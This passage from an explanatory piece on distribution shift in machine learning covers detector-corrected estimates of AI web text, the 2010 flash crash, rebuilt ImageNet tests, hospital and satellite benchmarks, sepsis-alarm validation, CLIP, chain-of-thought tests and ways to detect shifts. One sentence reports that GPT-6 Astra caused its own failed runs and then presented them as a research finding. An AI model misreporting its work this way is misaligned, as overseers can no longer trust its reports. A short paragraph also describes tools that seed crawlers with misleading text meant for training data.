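Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, and flags 25% of all pages. The true share of AI pages is then (25 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their detection rates come from benchmarks, some of them full of text from 2023 models. If current models are harder to detect, the true share is higher than the estimate, and researchers can't tell from unlabelled web pages whether they are. Their detector caught only 36% of the AI examples in languages other than English.

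Correcting for detector errors doesn't explain the large gap between the two estimates for existing English pages. Pew Research Center used the same archive and a version of the same detector, but its 10% figure is the uncorrected share of pages flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages and caught 72% of AI pages, the corrected figure would be about 13%. For it to be 33%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages. Different thresholds may account for some of the gap, and so may the choice of pages, since Visokay and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 500 characters of text. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

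They also differ on the trend. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has been rising faster, by about 8 points a year. The share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages replace old ones, but that alone wouldn't make it rise faster. The AI share of other kinds of page may be catching up with that of articles.

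Researchers can measure some changes in web text without an AI detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. This is a shift in p(x) for any model that reads web text, whether AI wrote the sentences or people started writing more like AI.

Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples and found that texts were more alike in meaning and more positive in tone in months with more AI writing. They found no significant link between AI writing and factual errors, although most Americans they surveyed believed there was one. Many other things also changed over those months, so the correlations don't establish that AI was the cause.

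Developers filter what they collect, so the share of AI text in a model's training data differs from the share in the archive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites but 11.6% on the most-linked ones. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less of it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also change one another's data within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*.

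They concluded that the trigger was an investor who wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The official account then runs as follows:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers.
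2. They soon began selling, largely to one another. In one period of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.
4. As prices fell, many automated systems paused and their owners withdrew from the market. With hardly any offers left, some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.
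5. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover.

Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 1,800 a minute and takes about 42 minutes to finish. If other programs pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, it sells 5,400 a minute and finishes in about 14 minutes, even though no more people want to own the contracts than before.

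The program's rule made sense if high volume meant that the market could absorb more sales. That afternoon, high volume partly meant that programs were trading with each other. The meaning of the input had changed, as in a concept shift, whether or not anyone had used machine learning to design the rule. Few past sales could have revealed the problem. The official report found only two single-day E-mini sales of at least this size in the previous 12 months. The same investor had made one of them, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

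The cause remains in dispute. The report didn't name the investor, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this kind of market manipulation. These explanations can all be partly right, since one large sale or one manipulator may do far more damage when other programs amplify the effect.

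### AI agents as authors, visitors and customers

AI's share of authorship is the easiest to measure, and it varies widely. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) classified 2.1% of recent British texts and 6.5% of Swedish ones as machine-written. Its detector wrongly flagged only one text in each country's earliest data, from before modern language models were publicly available. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a figure from the streaming service Deezer that 44% of newly uploaded tracks are AI-generated. The figure covers uploads rather than listening, so a music recommender would encounter the change mostly among tracks with no listening history.

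An AI detector's error rate depends on which results count as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but false alarms became much more common when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted. A college that trained a model on older essays therefore can't easily use detectors to tell which new essays resemble its training data.

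Some site owners now publish text meant for the programs that visit their sites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that feed machine-made text to the crawlers that collect training data. One fluent sports story mentions a baseball team that doesn't exist, and some of the code looks valid but does the opposite of what it should. Text from three of these sources had reached Common Crawl, including 495 distinct documents from a maze of generated pages. No text from five others was found there. Common Crawl adds billions of pages with each crawl, so a few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of it. This is evidence that people have begun using programs to deliberately influence the data other programs collect, but not that doing so has harmed any model.

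The effect of AI customers on other systems is still largely conjecture. A shop might have trained a fraud filter on people who browse before they buy. If honest customers send AI agents to shop for them, their orders may arrive within seconds and without browsing, which was a sign of fraud in the training data. The agents could also violate the independence part of the IID assumption, as copies of one spam message do. If thousands of customers use the same agent, one update could change all their behaviour on the same day.

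## How far does performance fall, and do stronger models fall less?

The accuracy drops described so far range from zero, for a digit classifier on MNIST's official split, to 36 points, for a spam filter moved to another company's mail. To find out how large a drop is typical, researchers have rebuilt old tests, collected data from new places and compared hundreds of models on both.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

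A second test set built the same way as the first is about the smallest shift anyone could arrange. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, chose pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, which produced a set of 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two graduate students did the work of the original labellers.

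They then tested models from a decade of research. The last column of the table shows each model's new error rate divided by its old one.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
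| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Chance can't explain falls of this size, since the sampling margin for 10,000 images is about one point. A more plausible suspect was the old test set itself, which researchers had reused for years while tuning their models. If that were the cause, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new images. In fact they gained more than on the old ones. For ImageNet, the results lie close to

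new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so ten extra points on the old test came with about eleven on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed either.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the difference to one step in how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who agreed that the picture showed the object. With only a few workers per picture, that share is a noisy measure, and some doubtful pictures got a high share by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the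 11.7-point fall remained unexplained, so a selection flaw that careful researchers had missed had lowered most models' scores by around eight points.

Whether the stronger models fell less depends on whether one measures lost accuracy or the relative increase in mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points and the weakest model's by 12.5. But the best model made nearly three times as many mistakes as its original test score implied, while the weakest made less than twice as many. A hospital or factory that used the test score to decide how many staff it needed to handle mistakes would therefore underestimate the workload by a larger proportion with the best model.

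### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites

The rebuilt tests show the effect a tiny shift can have. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied larger shifts in *WILDS*. They worked with specialists to assemble ten data sets from real applications, and split each one so that the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. Five of their results for standard training are below.

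| Task | Shift | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital absent from training | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Spotting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
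| Completing program code | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 is a score that gives every species equal weight, however rare. In the tumour task, half of the images contain a tumour, so guessing gives 50%. At a new hospital, the model kept less than half of its advantage over guessing. The hospitals mostly differ in how they stain and photograph the tissue.

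Data from a new place or a later period may be harder for any model. If wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, for example, a model trained on North American fields might miss just as many ears there as one trained on European fields. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test fixed and change the training data. In the satellite comparison, the model that scored 48.6 had some of the later images in its training data, while the model that scored 32.3 did not. Both were tested on the same kind of images, so the 16-point gap isn't due to a harder test. The tumour figure instead compares results on familiar hospitals with results on a new one, so some of its 23-point gap could reflect harder images.

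For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which performance fell a lot. They left out others they had tried in which it didn't fall appreciably, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can greatly reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Scores that lie along a line

The straight line in the ImageNet retest turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models ranging from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The abstract of Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), which includes this work, mentions more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts. The paper itself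 reports more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations, some of them of unfinished versions saved during training.

Both axes use the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so a step from 97% to 98% covers more distance than one from 50% to 51%. On these axes, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. More training data, longer training or a larger network moved a model along the line but not off it.

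This is much more regular than theory requires. The total variation bound allows two models with equal old scores to differ widely on new data, but on these shifts they usually don't. If a developer is choosing between two models, the one with the better test score will probably still be better after the shift. But the line generally runs below the diagonal where old and new accuracy are equal, so the better model usually loses accuracy too.

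People's performance seems to fall less than models' does. Miller and three colleagues had earlier made new versions of SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. On new Wikipedia passages, models showed no sign of having overfitted the old test. On passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, the models' average score fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, while human readers did about as well as before.

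The line also gives a way to separate two kinds of improvement. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined

effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from old accuracy

The line predicts that a model scoring 80% on the old ImageNet test will score 68.6% on the new one. A model that scores 72% instead has an effective robustness of 3.4 points, the amount by which it exceeds the prediction. If a model improves from 80% to 85% on the old test and its accuracy on the new one rises by the 5.6 points the line predicts, its effective robustness is zero. Among 204 ImageNet models, the main exceptions to the line were models trained on larger and more varied data, though not all of them scored above it.

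The line doesn't hold in some of the cases where developers would most like to rely on it. In the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy on data from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on data from the new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest, but pretraining made no such difference for satellite images.

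Models with better scores on the old test can even do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this reversal. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorize the wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on familiar data, but then lose accuracy when those features change. A ranking from the old test is therefore most useful when someone has already checked, on a similar shift, that models with better old scores also do better on the new data.

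### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Benchmarks leave out much of what happens when a hospital buys a model. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published much about its accuracy.

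Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Sepsis developed in roughly 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in about 181 of those 1,000 stays. About 22 of the alarms were right, and the model missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Its alarms had some value, because in the whole study it picked out 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis. But doctors would have had to look at about eight patients to find each true case.

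Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had left out the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on. Tuning the alert level would have changed the number of alarms and missed cases but not the AUC, which covers every possible alert level, so this part of the reply doesn't answer the main finding. Refitting the model to Michigan's patients might have changed the AUC.

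It is uncertain how much of the difference came from distribution shift. Miller lists sepsis models among those that "fail dramatically" when they move between hospitals, but Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently, and the researchers counted only scores from before the onset. Excluding later scores matters because one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole stay. The figure was 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The choice of which scores to count could therefore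 lead a vendor to report good performance and a hospital to find poor performance on the same patients.

The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic provide clearer evidence of shift. Across 24 American hospitals, the sepsis model's daily alarms rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Many of the new patients had COVID-19, which produces some of the same signs as sepsis.

A low AUC also doesn't settle whether an alarm helps. In a randomized trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and use a more widely accepted definition of onset. Epic also now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first, in effect conceding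 that one set of parameters won't work for every hospital.

### What CLIP had already seen

Broad pretraining means training a model on a huge and varied collection of data before using it for a particular task. The hope is that if the collection included every kind of hospital, camera and country, the model would rarely meet data unlike what it learned from. Hendrycks (2022), in *Machine Learning Safety*, found that pretraining improved several measures of robustness even where it did little for ordinary accuracy.

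OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the category name that fits best. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy on the original test, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

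| Test images | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and positions) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen to fool a ResNet | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The line from the ImageNet retest predicts that both models will score 64.4% on the rebuilt test. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. The last row is a less fair comparison, because the people who collected those photographs kept the ones that a network closely related to ResNet-101 got wrong.

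Fitting CLIP's last stage to ImageNet's training images raised its accuracy on the original test by 9 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests. CLIP's advantage had come partly from not having learned ImageNet's peculiarities.

Sketches and cartoons may have been new only to ResNet-101. The web is full of captioned examples, so CLIP's training data, which OpenAI didn't release, presumably included many. If so, they weren't a distribution shift for CLIP. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time. They found that the variety of the training images explained most of it, and that learning from captions instead of labels contributed little or nothing.

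Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues then removed familiar images from the training data in two studies. In the first, they took a public collection similar to CLIP's and removed the pictures that most resembled the test images. A model trained on the rest still did well overall, so near-copies of test images can't fully explain CLIP's performance. In the second, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed entire styles, leaving only natural photographs. Models trained on these did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's ability to recognize a sketch of a dog therefore comes from having seen sketches, though it doesn't need to have seen that particular one.

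The distinction matters for predicting how a model will perform on a kind of image that isn't on the web, such as pictures from a scanner a hospital installed last week. It may not matter to a user whose images resemble the training data, because a model trained on sketches works on sketches either way.

### Letter puzzles and language models

Researchers have had the same argument about language models, but the output of these models can look like reasoning. Many now write out intermediate steps before answering, called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these steps carry over to problems unlike those in training. Nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on, so the team trained its own models from scratch on letter puzzles.

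Zhao and colleagues tested a model on puzzles in which it had to apply two rules in order to a string of letters and write down the result of each. One rule replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ. Another moves each letter one position along the string. The model got every solution right for combinations of rules it had trained on, but almost none for a new combination, even when it had practised each rule in other combinations. It also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than usual. A little training on examples of the new kind soon fixed these failures, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had learned more patterns without learning to reason.

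The failure on new combinations of familiar rules is more informative than failure on a rule absent from the training data, because a person who knew both rules could apply them together. When a rule is absent, the training data don't determine what its symbol means, just as the odd numbers didn't determine the labels of the even ones.

The obvious criticism of this experiment is that its models were tiny. The main one had four layers and was not trained on any English text. It represented each token with 32 numbers, while commercial models use thousands. The experiment shows that written-out steps can be mere imitation, but larger networks often have abilities that small ones lack, so it leaves open whether the steps are also imitation in a model many thousands of times larger.

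Tests on larger models suggest that stronger models lose less accuracy. In 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. One small model's accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points, while that of OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the strongest models, fell by about 17.

More recent tests use material that models are unlikely to have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) sets programming tasks in private code licensed from companies, which isn't on the public internet. The best model in September, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of them. But there were only ten tasks, and no public tasks of the same difficulty to compare them with, so the result doesn't show how much the unfamiliar code lowered the score. The tasks might be just as hard for a model that had seen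 plenty of such code. Koh and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in the wheat example.

Whether models improve with practice is a better sign of what they can do with something unfamiliar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play a complex board game repeatedly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), models struggled to learn from experience in July 2026. Ou's later *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially over ten games. This is only one game, but a model that can learn while doing a task depends less on how well its training data covered that task.

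### When is a problem outside the training data?

It was easy to say what lay outside the training distribution of Forman's spam filter, but the same question has several conflicting answers for a model trained on much of the web.

The strictest definition counts a problem as outside the training data if its exact text never occurred there. By that definition, almost every problem is outside. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to multiply, far more than any collection of text could include, yet a model that multiplies two of them correctly has only applied a well-known method to new numbers.

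Almost nothing counts as outside the training distribution if we define "outside" by the support, meaning that a problem had zero probability in training. Nobody can write down the distribution that "the web" was drawn from, but almost any sentence had some chance of appearing there.

People usually call a problem new when problems of its kind were absent from the training data or rare in it. Whether a problem qualifies depends on how one sorts problems into kinds. A tax question might count as familiar because it is about tax, or as new because it combines two rules that no published example combines. Outsiders also can't look up how common a kind was, because companies often finish training with large numbers of practice tasks that they don't publish.

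The claim that models fail outside their training distribution can become circular. If a model solves a problem, a sceptic can say that the training data must have contained something similar, and if it fails, that the data must not have. No result could then prove the claim wrong. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a change in advance, such as new numbers, an added remark, private code or a later date, and comparing scores on problems with the change to scores on matched problems without it. This measures how much performance falls with that particular change, and doesn't require anyone to know what was in the training data.

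### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

The shift from benchmark questions to ordinary work is perhaps the one that matters most to people who buy these models. Epoch AI measured it on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its graders marked each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean the organization could hand the task over to the model.

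*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Both models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models in the title were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but Fable 5.2 scored about 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

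Distribution shift is one possible reason. Hong and colleagues note that companies sometimes train models towards the benchmarks, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. If one company did more of this training than the other, their models could have equal benchmark scores but unequal ability on other tasks, just as Irene and a classmate who knew the subject could both score 90% on the tutor's box of questions. Neither report shows that this happened.

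Stricter grading surely explains part of the gap between benchmark scores and 100% at work. A benchmark gives credit for a right answer, but an employer also rejects work for faults such as a cluttered chart. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a similarly demanding test, in which people judge whether AI has done a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The best model met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test began. Epoch also dropped a simple chart task once a model could usually do it, which lowers the average score. If the other eleven tasks average 65%, restoring that task with full marks would raise the average to 68%.

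But the same graders applied the same standard to both models, so strictness alone can't explain why one did so much better. One possible explanation is that the index combines many skills into one number, and the previous versions of these models had different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. Two models with equal averages will perform differently on any job that needs more of what one of them is good at. This is a change in the mix of tasks, like the rare cases that became common, and it can produce a gap even if neither model fails on unfamiliar material.

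Models rank differently on another set of work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rated it poor at software engineering. This counts against the idea that the model copes badly with real work in general.

Luck is also hard to rule out. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If November's had as many, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the 95% margin on the average gap would be about 20 points, wider than the gap itself. With so few tasks, a buyer would learn more from trying both models on a sample of their own work than from either the index or Epoch's test.

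## Can a shift be noticed and corrected in time?

Testing a model on a sample of this month's data shows how well it performs this month. The data keep changing after that, and the correct answers needed to test it again often arrive late or never. Operators therefore have to look for shifts mostly in unlabelled inputs.

### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of cases and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice when each case is described by a single number. It compares the share of old cases at or below each value with the share of new ones, and uses the largest gap. Suppose the number is the length of an email's longest run of capital letters, and the largest gap is at ten, with 60% of last year's emails at or below that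 length but only 52% of this month's. With 1,000 emails in each set, chance would produce a gap above about 6 points less than 5% of the time, so the 8-point gap counts as a shift.

Forman's messages have 57 numbers each. If those numbers were independent and a developer tested each one at the 5% level, at least one test would give a false alarm 95% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A gap then has to exceed about 9 points to count, so the 8-point gap no longer does.

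Developers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as they do to estimate the distance D in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. They train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If the inputs have not changed, it should be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck.

Rabanser and colleagues compared such methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise to the test images, rotated and zoomed them, removed some images of one class, or made tiny changes calculated to fool a network. Some methods compared the raw pixels, some first compressed each image to 32 numbers, and others compared the outputs of the classifier already in use. The table shows the percentage of shifts that each of five methods detected, by the number of new images available.

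| What the test used | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities for each class | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| The classifier's final answers only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Compression by an untrained network | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| A classifier trained to tell old from new | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The classifier's own probabilities worked best, and anyone who runs a classifier already has them. There was also a theoretical reason to try its outputs, because Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) had proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that under label shift, and with a reasonable classifier, the mix of predicted answers changes if and only if the mix of true answers does. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the approach also worked for many shifts that break the label-shift assumption.

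Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 100 images, the best method found 82% of the strong shifts and 14% of the weak ones. Even with 10,000 images, it found only 54% of the weak ones. Whether a shift is noticed in time also depends on how quickly cases arrive. A large email service receives 10,000 messages almost at once, but a clinic that sees 20 patients a day needs 50 days to collect 1,000 cases.

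Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A team that runs a fresh test every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 a year.

### A detected shift may be harmless

With enough data, a test will detect any difference, however trivial. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from angles between 0 and 175 degrees and tested it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier did just as well on the new views. The leaning sixes in MNIST were another such case.

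To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling the new cases that the old-versus-new classifier is most confident about and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the new cases. Because the method picks the cases least like the old data, it can exaggerate the damage. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but needs more labels to find problems that affect few cases.

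A harmful shift can also leave the distributions of the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged, as when everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog". A test at the 5% level then raises an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as when there is no shift. This is a serious gap for tabular data, where Liu, Wang and colleagues traced most large falls in accuracy to changes in p(y given x). In practice the inputs often change at the same time, so an input test may still raise an alarm, but it will have detected the change in the inputs rather than the change in p(y given x).

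### Estimating accuracy without labels

What an operator usually wants to know is the model's current accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple way to estimate it from the model's confidence:

1. Measure accuracy on held-out data from the old distribution. Say it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those old cases exceed. Say it is 0.7.
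3. Count the new, unlabelled cases above 0.7. If 78% of them are, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The method assumes only that the confidence cutoff that matched the model's accuracy before the shift still matches it afterwards. A confidence of 0.7 doesn't have to mean a 70% chance of being right. On new versions of ImageNet collected in other ways, the best variant's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence and 6.2 for counting how often two separately trained models disagree. On satellite images, the method's average error was 2.7 points.

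The method did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of a familiar category, for example when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog is given others. Its average error on four such data sets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and other methods did worse. An operator probably most wants an estimate in these cases.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. The medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity shows why. When half the population was ill, 55% of results were positive. Suppose the share of positive results falls to 23.5%, and nobody knows who is ill.

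- If this is a label shift, 5% of people are now ill and the test is right for 80.5% of them all.
- If it is a covariate shift, a positive result still means an 82% chance of illness and a negative one 11%. Then 28% of people are ill, and the test is right for 87%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled results perfectly. No formula gives the right accuracy in both cases, so the operator has to know something about the cause.

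### Learners that may refuse

Instead of always returning a model, a learning algorithm could be free to decline. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and then either reject the task or return a classifier. Such an algorithm has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

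- If it returns a classifier, the deployment error is at most a chosen ε.
- If the deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a classifier.

The second condition stops it from rejecting everything.

To picture one of their methods in two dimensions, suppose the correct rule is a straight line through the origin, with spam on one side, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree. The fitted line and the true one can then disagree only inside a double wedge that covers 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin. The algorithm counts the deployment inputs in the wedge. If 1% of them lie there, the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time, wherever the other inputs have moved. If 30% do, the algorithm rejects. It needs no deployment labels.

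The guarantee relies on the same rule being right before and after the shift. When no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guaranteed limit on error rises in proportion to λ, the combined error of the best single rule on the two distributions. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this type can avoid that increase. Flipped labels therefore make this guarantee uninformative, as they did Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

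The results also require the training inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. For some kinds of rule, the test takes a great deal of computation. One example is a yes-or-no rule whose answer never switches from yes to no when an input increases. With d inputs, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, while testable learning takes time that grows like 2 to the power of a constant multiple of d. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for ordinary learning and 10³⁰ for testable learning.

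Another weakness is that the second condition guarantees acceptance only when the inputs haven't changed at all, so an algorithm may reject harmless shifts. Later in 2024, Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty and two of the original authors addressed this with algorithms that must also accept small shifts.

### Counting rare cases more heavily

If a developer has good reason to believe that only p(x) has changed, the old labelled data are still useful. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the model got 2% of common cases and 40% of rare ones wrong, and rare cases grew from 5% of the data to 50%. Importance weighting gives each old example the ratio of its kind's new share to its old one:

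weight of a rare case = 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

weight of a common case = 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53

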